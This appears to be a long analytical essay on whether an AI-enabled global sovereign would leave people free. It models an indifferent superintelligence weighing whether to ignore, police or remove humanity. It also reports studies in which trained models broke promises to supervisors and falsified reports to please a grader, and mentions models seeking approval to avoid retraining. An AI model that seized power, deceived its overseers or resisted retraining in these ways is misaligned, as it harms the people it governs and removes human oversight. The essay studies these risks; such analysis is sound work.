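In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson worries that a world government might decay as software does, though he presents this as an open question. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, its once-separate parts come to depend on one another, and each change becomes harder to make than the last. Eventually the owners throw the program away and write a new one. Hanson thinks legal systems become tangled in much the same way, and that empires decay too.

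Some of his examples are weaker than others. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, but the research he cites finds they are no more likely to disappear in any given year. Empires do fall, but often they had a neighbour ready to invade or a province ready to break away. A decaying world government with loyal machines would face neither threat. It might become slower and more wasteful for thousands of years, leaving its subjects worse off but no freer.

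A sovereign could also repair itself. The emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified and reorganised, and a superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own software more easily. But every rewrite might change its goals, and without rewrites the system would become less and less suited to the world. Hanson's objection is therefore most convincing when combined with the worry about drift.

Competition normally counters decay by replacing whatever has stopped working. Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that stronger governments could let societies function with much less competition, so their cultures might drift further into dysfunction. Hanson expects the resulting differences between places to be useful in the long run, which makes sense if well-run places can outgrow or replace badly run ones. Under a single sovereign, that could happen only if the sovereign maintained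 several societies and let some fail.

Competition might also come from inside the regime. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI agents could have goals of their own, and that human leaders might have to bargain with them. A dictator would then again depend on supporters who could refuse orders, which would make the regime much less secure. But this is a failure of alignment, and the AI systems could take over themselves, leaving people no freer. New technology might also give ordinary people cheap and very destructive weapons, which Goldstein and Salib think could make leaders more afraid of their citizens. That would matter most before a sovereign had secured its position, because a secure sovereign would quickly ban such weapons.

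Hanson thinks that a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years, so its rule would not last forever, though for human purposes a billion years is practically forever. 80,000 Hours doubts that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would be perpetual, but quotes Ord's point that they could ruin humanity's prospects even if they weren't. If a regime lasted a million years and left its people more likely to die out than to recover, its collapse would do them little good.

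MacAskill's book suggests that humanity might spend centuries debating its values before doing anything irreversible, and that international rules could limit how large any country becomes. Hanson replies that a central authority strong enough to enforce this could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. MacAskill could answer that without such an authority, the most aggressive society might win. Neither risk is easy to dismiss, and the choice between them depends on whether people could build an authority that was able to stop a conqueror but unable to seize control itself.

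### Rulers who change their minds

A ruler nobody can overthrow may still decide to stop ruling. Finnveden and colleagues allow for institutions that are stable against everything except certain people's decisions, and a human-directed sovereign could easily be such an institution. Its army might obey the dictator perfectly for a thousand years and then obey an order to hold elections.

Even a small chance that a ruler gives up power adds up over a long enough time. An immortal dictator with a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving up power each year would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years, and would almost certainly do so within ten thousand. But the same arithmetic applies to free societies, which might have a small chance each year of falling under permanent rule. The long-run outcome depends on which of these changes people can still reverse. After a dictator gives up power,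 another could take over unless people find a reliable way to prevent it.

MacAskill agrees that a dictator might give up power or think carefully about what is right, but considers this less likely than it would be in an open society. People often improve their moral views because others argue with them, and a dictator may have nobody who does. The dictator could also prevent any later change of mind by handing power to an AI system with fixed goals or by altering their own brain. For example, they might choose to obey a particular religious teacher and ensure that they never want to stop.

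Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. A cautious dictator might prefer to keep every option open. But a dictator who built such an institution even once, perhaps during a crisis or out of fear of growing soft, could not undo the choice.

Everyone who thinks about morality for long enough might reach similar conclusions, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. A tyrannical sovereign could then reason its way to something better. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, in this case, their claim that an institution could be made to keep any set of values would be false for institutions that take philosophy seriously. It would still be true for those that refused to think about moral questions.

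Goldstein and Salib argue that refusing to think has a downside. Somebody who moves to the desert to avoid unwelcome ideas may die there without passing on any beliefs, while somebody who goes out to persuade others risks being persuaded. If open debate tends to favour truth over ideas that are merely catchy, moral views should improve. But a global sovereign could avoid unwelcome ideas without isolating itself, and it wouldn't need to persuade anyone. Because it would have no competitors to lose to, it could ignore every moral argument for a million years, so hope for moral progress depends on its being curious.

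### Supremacy without control of human life

An indifferent sovereign might make its supremacy permanent without fixing how people lived under it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that authoritarian governments try to control ideas because ideas can turn their supporters against them. A sovereign with truly loyal AI systems would have little reason to care what its subjects believed, since people couldn't threaten it.

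Human history could therefore continue for a very long time. Religions might spread and disappear, and people might set up democracies, lose them and win them back. The forces that Caplan thinks weakened past dictatorships would still weaken human ones, because their leaders would still die and their people could still envy neighbouring countries. A human tyrant might fall within a few decades while the sovereign remained in power.

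The sovereign would still limit what people could achieve. Like Tegmark's gatekeeper, it would probably block any rival superintelligence, and it might forbid people to settle space without permission. It could also interfere with things that seem harmless. If its AI systems were stable only as long as they were never exposed to certain arguments, it might stop people from discussing those arguments, even though it had no interest in human philosophy for its own sake. If it relied on an older kind of AI because that kind had more stable goals, it might ban better kinds.

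A tyrant's subjects could hope for value drift, since almost any change in the tyrant's goals might be an improvement. People under an indifferent sovereign that had no use for their land would have more reason to fear such drift. A small shift in the sovereign's goals might lead it to cure their diseases, but it might equally lead it to start using the oceans to cool its computers.

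## What would a human ruler do with secure power?

Rulers have usually had to give people something in return for their work, taxes and military service. A human-directed sovereign with enough loyal machines would need none of these, so its treatment of people would depend much more on what the ruler happened to want.

### Why rulers needed people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people's interests fairly well mainly because they need those people's cooperation. A state that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army drawn from the whole population had good reason to extend political rights. Elections matter too, but they are only the most visible form of this dependence. Even tax collection relies on most people paying without an official watching them.

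Autocrats face a weaker version of the same pressure. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. A dictator also can't do too much harm to the families from which the army and police recruit, because soldiers can let a regime fall by staying in their barracks while others overthrow it.

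Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that labour gives people unusual leverage because nobody can confiscate it. A government can take a surgeon's house and savings, but it needs the surgeon to perform operations. This protection was never complete, since slavery and labour camps show that force can extract a great deal of work. It was probably strongest for work that is hard to supervise, such as mathematics, where a guard can't see whether someone is really trying.

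### A state that can do without them

AI could replace citizens as the main source of tax revenue, as soldiers and police, and as the people who write and apply the law. For example, if a government got 90% of its income from its citizens and a tenth of them stopped paying, it would lose 9% of its income. If it got only 5% from them and the rest from automated companies, the same protest would cost it 0.5%. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that laws drafted by AI might become too complicated for people to follow without an AI system to explain them. People might then have to ask the government's own software what legal rights they still had.

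Nobody has to plan any of this. Governments would replace officials with AI because it was cheaper and faster, because rival states were doing it, and because obedient AI systems don't take bribes or build their own following. A global sovereign would have no rival states to keep up with, but most of the replacement might have happened before it took power.

An obvious remedy is to pay everyone an income out of the profits from AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could leave people politically weaker, because the government would no longer depend on them for money and they would depend on it. Hadshar imagines a future United States in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the best handouts wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Most voters accept this because they are getting richer.

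These forecasts are fairly uncertain. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions after AGI as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. But progress might be interrupted. If mass unemployment wrecked the economy, companies might stop building data centres and governments would need their citizens again. The assumption is more likely to hold for a global sovereign, which would already have the machines it needed.

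### The evidence from oil

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' earnings, usually from oil sold abroad. Political scientists call them rentier states. Since 1970, scholars have argued that these governments can ignore their people because they don't have to tax them.

Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, looks at 114 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960 or when they later became independent. Countries with more oil income tended to spend less of the period up to 2006 as democracies, and no country with a high income from oil and gas successfully became democratic. Ross also cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Oil most reliably keeps existing autocracies in place. The evidence that it turns democracies into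 autocracies is weaker, which fits Norway, a democracy long before it found oil.

Scholars don't agree on why oil has this effect, and whether the comparison with AI holds depends on the reason. One explanation is that the ruler doesn't need to tax people, but oil money also lets a ruler bribe rivals and hire more police. Other minerals don't seem to have the same effect, though few bring in as much money. Oil seems to have had this effect only since the 1970s.

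Others doubt that extracting resources generally makes democracy less likely. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) found that it doesn't, according to Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations. The paper's data start long before the 1970s, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the pattern comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think that counting the small principalities there introduces survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Once they correct for it, they find no general curse. Latin American oil producers and Indonesia became democracies, and oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Mexico also democratised, but Ross classes its oil wealth as modest, so the two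 accounts conflict a little less than they seem to.

The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues but still lost power in 1979. The sociologist Theda Skocpol attributed this partly to his lack of an alliance with any independent social class. In the end his army declared itself neutral, which an army of loyal robots would not do.

A ruler with superintelligence could probably get away with more than the rulers of oil states, who all still need human soldiers and engineers. Life under such a ruler may also be less comfortable than in the Gulf monarchies, which give their citizens generous benefits partly to keep the loyalty of people who could cause trouble. A ruler who didn't need anyone's loyalty would need another reason to be generous.

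### Repression or neglect

When people lose their leverage, a ruler risks less by repressing them. A king who massacred the peasants had fewer peasants to tax and might face a revolt, but a ruler with machines would have neither problem. That ruler would also have less reason to repress people, with no work to extort and no revolt to prevent. Because the loss of leverage removes some of the restraints on tyrants and some of their motives, it could lead to a police state or to a ruler who never thinks about the public.

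Neglect could kill a great many people. Hadshar takes seriously the possibility of mass starvation once nobody can earn a wage, and notes that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve when they could prevent it at very little cost.

On the other hand, generosity could cost a ruler very little. World output is somewhat over $110 trillion a year. If machines raised it a hundredfold, to about $11,000 trillion, giving 8 billion people $20,000 a year each would take about 1.5% of it. Rich countries currently give around 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid. A ruler who gave the same share would still hand out about $4,000 a person each year. That is nearly four times the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, though it would buy less if food and land became much more expensive. If the ruler gave nothing, people would have to feed themselves using whatever land the machines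 didn't occupy.

A ruler can control people and neglect them at the same time. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ran gas-rich Turkmenistan until his death in 2006, renamed the months, one of them after himself, and made knowledge of his book part of the driving test. He also dismissed about 15,000 health workers and had conscripts fill in for many of them.

### Who ends up in charge

One reason to expect the worst is that ruthless people are more likely to seize power. Forethought's note on human takeover suggests that anyone who took over the world would probably have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathic callousness). It identifies sadism and revenge as particular concerns.

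Selection can make a rare kind of person common at the top. Suppose that 1% of people would enjoy making others suffer, and that these people are *k* times as likely as anyone else to try to seize power and succeed. Their share among successful usurpers is then

0.01*k* ÷ (0.01*k* + 0.99).

If *k* is 10, about 9% of usurpers are sadists. If *k* is 100, half of them are.

Nobody knows the real value of *k*, which would depend on the route to power. An elected president whose country happened to build superintelligence first wouldn't have gone through the same filter as a general who spent years planning a coup. But a president who chose to keep this power rather than share it or give it up would have gone through a different kind of filter.

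### Does power make people worse?

Power might also corrupt people who started out decent. Psychologists have tried to test this, with mixed results.

In the best-known study, at Stanford in 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. Some guards became so abusive that he stopped the study after six days of a planned two weeks. The study is poor evidence that power alone caused the abuse, because archives later showed that organisers had encouraged the guards to be tough. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC, published in 2006, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. Towards the end, though, some participants were planning a harsher regime of their own.

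Many later experiments don't give anyone real power. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked students to write about a time when they had power over somebody, or when somebody had power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had written about having power were nearly three times as likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. But Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychology experiments with more than 3,000 people, found practically no effect of power on perspective-taking.

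Experiments with money at stake are more convincing. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders who decided how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could enrich themselves by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. They did this more often when they had more followers or more options. More honest leaders behaved better at first, but they also got worse over time.

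Other work suggests that the effect of power depends on the person and the circumstances. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen (2009) found that people with power became aggressive when they felt incompetent, and that boosting their sense of self-worth removed this effect.

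None of these studies comes close to testing absolute and permanent power. The leaders in Bendahan's game controlled small sums for a short time under someone else's rules. Nobody could punish them for losing, and they couldn't have anyone killed. Researchers can't ethically give a volunteer total control over other people, and no dictator has ever been entirely safe, so applying these results to a global sovereign requires a very large extrapolation.

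### Might security make a ruler better?

An optimist can use this gap to argue that history is misleading. On this view, past rulers were cruel largely because they were frightened, greedy or badly informed, and a loyal superintelligence would deal with all three.

Fear is the clearest motive for rulers' cruelty. A monarch who lost the throne often lost his life, and sometimes his children's, so he had reason to kill possible rivals early. Greed explains much of the rest. Russian landowners exploited their serfs for income, and King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Ignorance has also killed on a huge scale. In 1959 a Soviet official promised to triple the Ryazan region's meat deliveries, and met the target by slaughtering so many breeding and dairy animals that production collapsed. He killed himself the following year. An honest superintelligent adviser would have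 told Soviet leaders that the promise was absurd.

Once these pressures are gone, a ruler's own preferences decide everything, and most people wish others more good than harm. Even very slight concern for strangers would be enough to make a ruler generous when generosity requires almost no sacrifice. The ruler would also have centuries to think, with the best adviser in history, and would presumably rather be remembered as a hero than a monster. Forethought concedes a weaker point, that people with dark traits often behave badly because they gain from it, and that a secure world leader would have less to gain. Fast and Chen's results also lend some support, since their powerful participants became aggressive only when they felt inadequate.

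The argument works best against the idea that a secure ruler would repeat every crime of an insecure one. It is much less convincing as a reason to expect moral growth. Leopold treated Belgians tolerably while his agents were terrorising the Congolese. Rubber explains why he wanted to exploit the Congo, but he also faced a parliament in Belgium and no such check in Africa. Without the rubber he would have lost that motive, but the Congolese would still have had no protection if he had found another reason to harm them.

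The adviser is another weak point, because the ruler decides what kind of adviser to have. Powerful people often prefer flattery, and current AI systems already tend to tell users what they want to hear. A ruler who ordered an AI to be more flattering would probably soon forget having done so, so the memory of giving the order would offer little lasting protection.

Comfort may not do much to make a ruler rethink their moral views either. People often do so because something has gone wrong in their lives, and a ruler with unlimited entertainment could put off moral philosophy forever.

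Even with a very long time to think, the ruler could make a mistake that nobody can undo. Suppose that each year there is a chance *a* that the ruler makes a good irreversible decision, such as setting up a free constitution with real safeguards, and a chance *b* of a bad one, such as handing power to an AI system with cruel instructions. Whichever comes first is final. If both chances are small and stay the same, the probability that the good decision comes first is about *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 1% and *b* at 2%, that probability is about one in three, whether the ruler lives for a thousand years or a million. More time for reflection helps only if it makes good decisions more likely relative to bad ones.

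Even someone who accepts the optimistic case could reasonably put the chance of a horrible ruler at several per cent, because a small minority of people enjoy cruelty and secure power would leave them free to inflict it.

### Reasons to control people who pose no threat

Fear and greed should fade once a ruler has nothing to fear and nothing more to gain, and a ruler with no other interest in people might then leave them alone. But security doesn't satisfy ideology, the desire for revenge or the wish to be admired, and these motives give a ruler reasons to interfere even with harmless people.

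Ideology can make rulers stricter even when their power is secure, as it seems to have done with the Taliban. They retook Afghanistan in 2021 and soon had no serious rival for control of the country. They still kept girls out of secondary school and then, in December 2022, banned women from universities. These policies led foreign governments to withhold aid and diplomatic recognition, so they're hard to explain as a way of holding on to power. A ruler who believes that people are living sinfully, or that a better kind of human being is possible, has a reason to watch them at home even if they could never rebel. Such a ruler might think of this as kindness and, unlike an indifferent ruler, might care about the people being watched.

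Superintelligence would make revenge much easier. Past dictators could punish only the enemies they knew about. A ruler with superintelligence could search old messages and recordings for anyone who had ever mocked them, including a classmate from forty years ago. Grudges tend to weaken over time, so a ruler who lived for centuries might eventually forgive these people, but the ruler could act on the grudges from the first day, and forgiveness would not help anyone who had already died.

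The wish to be admired is the hardest of these to predict, because a ruler could satisfy it by treating people well. Ending disease would make almost anyone popular. But praise from frightened people is worth little, and a ruler who noticed this might start testing whether the praise was sincere, or ask the superintelligence to alter people so that it was. Rulers may also want to be admired for something in particular, as the emperor Nero wanted to be admired as a great performer. According to the historian Suetonius, nobody could leave the theatre while Nero was singing, and some of the audience pretended to be dead so that they would be carried out.

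## When would a superintelligence leave human affairs alone?

Grudges, creeds and a desire for praise can lead human rulers to interfere with harmless people. An autonomous AI sovereign might have none of these motives. Whether it left people alone would then depend on its goals and on how often people got in the way of them.

### Intelligence doesn't settle what an AI wants

Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means roughly skill at working out how to achieve goals, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could therefore be just as good at physics, diplomacy and war as one that wanted to end poverty.

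There are a few exceptions. A thermostat can't have the goal of preserving democracy, because it can't represent democracy. A superintelligence whose overriding goal was to be stupid presumably wouldn't stay superintelligent for long.

A more serious objection is that a mind clever enough to discover moral truths would also care about them. Defenders of the thesis reply that an agent can know something is wrong and do it anyway, as a fraudster may understand exactly why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Philosophers who think that real moral knowledge always motivates would say that the fraudster doesn't fully understand. They may be right, but an indifferent sovereign would need only the fraudster's kind of understanding, which would let it predict what people would object to without sharing their objections.

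The thesis implies that indifference is possible, but not that it is likely. Developers train today's models on human writing and then reward them for doing what people ask, so a model's goals aren't picked at random from all conceivable goals and may well involve people in some way.

### Why an indifferent AI would still want power

Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The AI that calculates pi would find more digits if it had more computers and electricity, and would stop finding them if somebody switched it off or changed its goal. It therefore has reasons to gain resources, protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and stop anyone who might interfere, even though it doesn't value power for its own sake. An AI that wanted to breed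 the perfect orchid would have nearly the same reasons.

The strength of these reasons depends on the AI's goal. An AI trying to compute as many digits of pi as possible could always use another computer, because the digits never end. If it wanted exactly a billion digits, one ordinary computer could produce them within the hour. It might then use more machines to check its answer, but each check would be less useful than the last, and it would hardly need to take over a country to run them. An AI with a limited goal should therefore want fewer resources, though it would still have some reason to stay in charge until it had finished.

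An AI could have no preference about how people live and still be determined to stop a few of the things they do.

### What would get in its way

Human activity could obstruct a sovereign either by threatening its power or by using up something it needed.

| Human activity | Why the sovereign might object | What it could probably allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building a rival AI | The rival could overthrow it or demand a share of its resources | Ordinary software and weaker AI |
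| Attacking infrastructure | It depends on power stations, chip factories and cables | Wars fought well away from its machines |
| Claiming land, energy or matter | Its own projects may need the same things | Farms and cities in places it has no use for |
| Leaving for space | Settlers could claim resources first, or arm themselves out of sight | Travel within range of its sensors |

A rival AI is probably the most dangerous of these, since humans would already have built one superintelligence and might build another. That makes the way humans ignore most other species weak evidence that a superintelligence would mostly ignore humans, because beetles, for example, have never built anything that could replace humanity.

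The sovereign would have little reason to ask what people intended. A fishing boat that accidentally cut an undersea cable would do as much damage as a saboteur, and the sovereign might respond to both by keeping boats out of the area.

Distance would make interstellar settlements hard for the sovereign to monitor. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so the sovereign would learn of a rival AI there more than four years after settlers built it. Stopping the settlers' ship from leaving would be much easier.

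### The least it would have to forbid

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, writing for Forethought, suggest that a dominant institution might only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar economic or military strength, or colonising space beyond its control. They assume that the institution wants to stay dominant, at least as a means to something else. Most autonomous sovereigns would want this if Bostrom and Omohundro are right about intermediate goals.

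The list covers only threats to the institution's power, so a sovereign that wanted people's land or energy would interfere more. An indifferent sovereign might also interfere less, leaving people exposed to some of the weapons they feared most. An engineered virus could kill billions of people without harming any computers. A sovereign whose robots did all its repairs would have no reason to prevent that, though it would certainly stop anyone from aiming a nuclear missile at its data centres.

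Even the short list requires surveillance. Rocket launches are easy to see, and a large data centre is hard to hide because of the electricity it uses. But if somebody could train a dangerous AI on a few home computers, the sovereign would have to look inside homes. The smaller a dangerous project could be, the more closely the sovereign would have to watch people, and it might record everything in their private lives even if it had no interest in them.

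The sovereign would also need a veto over human governments. A parliament could decide taxes, schools, marriage law and the punishment for burglary, but it couldn't fund a rival superintelligence or a fleet of colony ships. Elections could continue, and a party that promised to build such a fleet might win, but the sovereign would stop it, for instance by disabling the shipyards. Religions could continue too, except perhaps one that required its followers to destroy the machines. This leaves open whether people would be free.

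The sovereign would probably tell people the rules, if only to save itself trouble. If it didn't, they would have to infer the limits from which activities failed without explanation, and they might guess wrong and give up many harmless ones. An indifferent sovereign wouldn't correct their mistakes unless those mistakes inconvenienced it.

### When would interfering be worth the trouble?

A simple illustration, with made-up numbers, shows how threat, cost and competition for resources could change a sovereign's behaviour. Suppose that in any year some human activity has a chance *p* of damaging the sovereign's plans, that the damage would cost it *L*, and that preventing the activity would cost it *C*. If it doesn't care about people, it interferes when

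*pL* > *C*.

If *L* is 1 million units and *C* is 1 unit, the sovereign interferes whenever the chance of damage, *p*, is above one in a million. It might therefore close a laboratory whose work was almost certainly harmless. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily make it interfere less. A more intelligent sovereign would have less to fear from people, but it could also police them with fewer resources. If *p* and *C* both fell to a tenth of their previous values, its decision would be the same.

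Now let the sovereign choose between ignoring people, policing them and removing them altogether. Removal could mean moving people, confining them or killing them, as long as they no longer posed a threat or used anything the sovereign wanted. Let *R* be the yearly value to the sovereign of the land, energy and matter that people use, and let *K* be the cost of removal, spread over the years that follow. If policing prevents 99% of the expected damage, the yearly costs are:

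- ignoring people: *pL* + *R*
- policing them: *C* + 0.01*pL* + *R*
- removing them: *K*

In the starting case, the chance of damage is 1 in a billion, and people's resources are worth 0.1 units to the sovereign. Policing people takes 1 unit, and removing them takes 50. *L* stays at 1 million throughout.

| Situation | Cost of ignoring | Cost of policing | Cost of removal | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
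| Starting case | 0.1 | 1.1 | 50 | Ignore |
| The chance of damage rises to 1 in 10,000 | 100.1 | 2.1 | 50 | Police |
| The chance is 1 in 10,000 and policing costs 80 | 100.1 | 81.1 | 50 | Remove |
| Starting case, but people's resources are worth 200 | 200 | 201 | 50 | Remove |
| Their resources are worth 200 and removal costs 500 | 200 | 201 | 500 | Ignore |

Narrow policing is the sovereign's best choice when people are dangerous, easy to watch and not using much that it wants. Competition for resources never gives the sovereign a reason to prefer policing to neglect, because both leave people where they are. Harmless people are therefore safe from removal only while the sovereign doesn't want the land or resources they live on, or while moving them would take too much effort.

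In the last row, the sovereign wants the land but would lose more than it gained by clearing it, so it leaves the land alone. This might happen early on, while people could still fight back or the sovereign needed them to repair its machines. Removing people would become easier as it built more robots, and the land might become more valuable as it used up more accessible supplies elsewhere, so a century of neglect would be weak evidence that the neglect would continue.

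The calculation so far leaves out what people would lose. Suppose they would lose 1 billion units from removal, and the sovereign counted their losses at one millionth of its own. This would add 1,000 units to the loss it counts for removal, so removal would never be the option with the smallest loss in the table. Because so little concern could change the sovereign's choice, it matters whether training would produce an AI with no concern for people at all.

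### Would a trained AI be indifferent to people?

Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often an automatic program) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. As in the earlier example of the software-repair system, training might give the model the goal of getting the grader's approval instead of the goal its developers intended. The two goals are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

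In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described a way to separate them. They trained pairs of copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles and memos. One copy might learn that the grader rewarded single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leaders wanted double ones, and the other copy would learn the reverse. Both kinds of quotation mark work equally well. If each copy used the marks it had learned the grader rewarded, it was putting the grader ahead of the company's leaders.

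The researchers tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points in a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader on average, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leaders or an imaginary European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training.

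The next test was more serious than the one involving quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
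| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's 87% was close to its usual rate, so the documents mainly made it more honest when it thought honesty would score well. The pattern was similar in a test that tempted it to falsify reports to a regulator. Højmark and colleagues also tested a different model, which Redwood Research had trained on tasks it could pass by cheating. On one coding choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

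The study's evidence that reward-seeking grows over an ordinary training run comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers also cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders grew while it trained Claude Fable 5, which is related evidence but not a direct measurement of reward-seeking. In December 2026, LessWrong user vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The effect may depend on how a company trains its models. The invented documents may also not have worked properly on Olmo, since Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable results and warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

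### Why a trait spreads during training

An AI's eventual attitude to people would depend partly on which habits its training strengthened. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict this. If a behaviour appears in a fraction *π* of a model's attempts and scores *Ā* better than average, each round of training strengthens it by

Δ*θ* = *κη* · *π* · *Ā*,

where *κη* is a constant for the training method. A behaviour that appears in 20% of attempts therefore gains 20 times as much in a round as an equally well-rewarded one that appears in 1%. The report's developers found that they could predict changes more accurately by using both a behaviour's starting frequency and its reward advantage.

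There is some reason to doubt that training would produce complete indifference to people. A model that has learned from human writing probably starts out thinking about what people want fairly often, and if doing so earns higher scores, training should make it more common. But thinking about what people want helps with manipulating them as well as caring for them, so training could reinforce the habit without producing any concern for their welfare.

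Reasoning about the grader could spread for a similar reason. *Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model in which an AI can either learn a separate trick for each kind of task or work out what the grader wants. If reasoning about the grader improves scores and carries over well between tasks, adding more kinds of task can make it dominant even if it was very rare at first. The model hasn't yet been tested experimentally, and *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at the tricks doesn't help with pleasing the grader.

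In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training set-ups. They argue that measurements would give researchers a common way to compare and test claims about training that are now mostly qualitative. The framework could also help developers find out why an unwanted trait is spreading while they can still change the training. Developers couldn't use it to determine what a superintelligence would ultimately want, because a trait may be common for many reasons, and an AI that gains power will face situations unlike any in its training.

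### An approval-seeker with nobody above it

An AI that wanted human approval wouldn't ignore people. It would need them to exist and keep approving, but it might get their approval by deceiving them, drugging them or raising children to praise everything it did. An AI that wanted data about people would need them too. It might leave them undisturbed to observe their natural behaviour, or cause a famine to see how they responded.

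However, the grader in Højmark and colleagues' study was an automatic program, and an AI that wanted a high score from a program might have little use for people once it controlled the program. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, one reader imagines a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. One version has no interest in the user's life. It sets its own reward to infinity, wipes out humanity and builds a fortress around its processors. Another is interested in almost nothing but the user, whom it forces to exercise forever, with drugs to keep them young and strong enough to continue.

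Højmark and colleagues also distinguish between a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Their method can't tell the two apart. After a takeover, the model with another goal would have no reason to keep seeking approval, and it might be indifferent to people even though it had seemed attentive throughout training. No experiment has shown what a model does once nobody has authority over it. *Physics of RL* allows that a reward-seeker might even behave well if it kept considering what a good grader would reward.

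Developers can also try to train models directly to care about people. OpenAI has built a set of realistic conversations about health, education, law and other subjects to measure and train traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. It reports evidence that this kind of training could make models helpful to humanity as well as safer. If a model's concern for people lasted until it became sovereign, they would have much less reason to fear neglect, but it might not leave them alone. To protect their health, for example, it might ban cigarettes as well as cure lung cancer.

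## Would an indifferent sovereign let humans survive?

An AI with some lasting concern for people might ban cigarettes, but it probably wouldn't let everyone die for its own convenience. It's less clear what a sovereign with no concern for people would do. Many people think it would leave humans alone, because the Earth is a tiny part of space. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, since groups with conflicting goals have often lived side by side without catastrophe. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* adds that even selfish humans set aside large areas for conservation, and that keeping people well would take very little of a superintelligence's resources.

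These arguments make a good case that a sovereign would give up little by sparing people, but they don't explain why one that wanted nothing from people would give up even that much.

### The price of sunlight

A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. Earth would then go dark unless the collectors left a gap for sunlight to reach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky addresses this gap in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns against building superintelligence.

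The gap could be very small. The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*² on an imaginary sphere of area 4π*d*² around the Sun, where *d* is the distance between them. With *R* at 6,370 km and *d* at 150 million km, the Earth's share of the Sun's light is

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *R*² ÷ 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send strangers $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. He would spend it on something he wanted, but then the reason would be that he wanted it, not that he was rich. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

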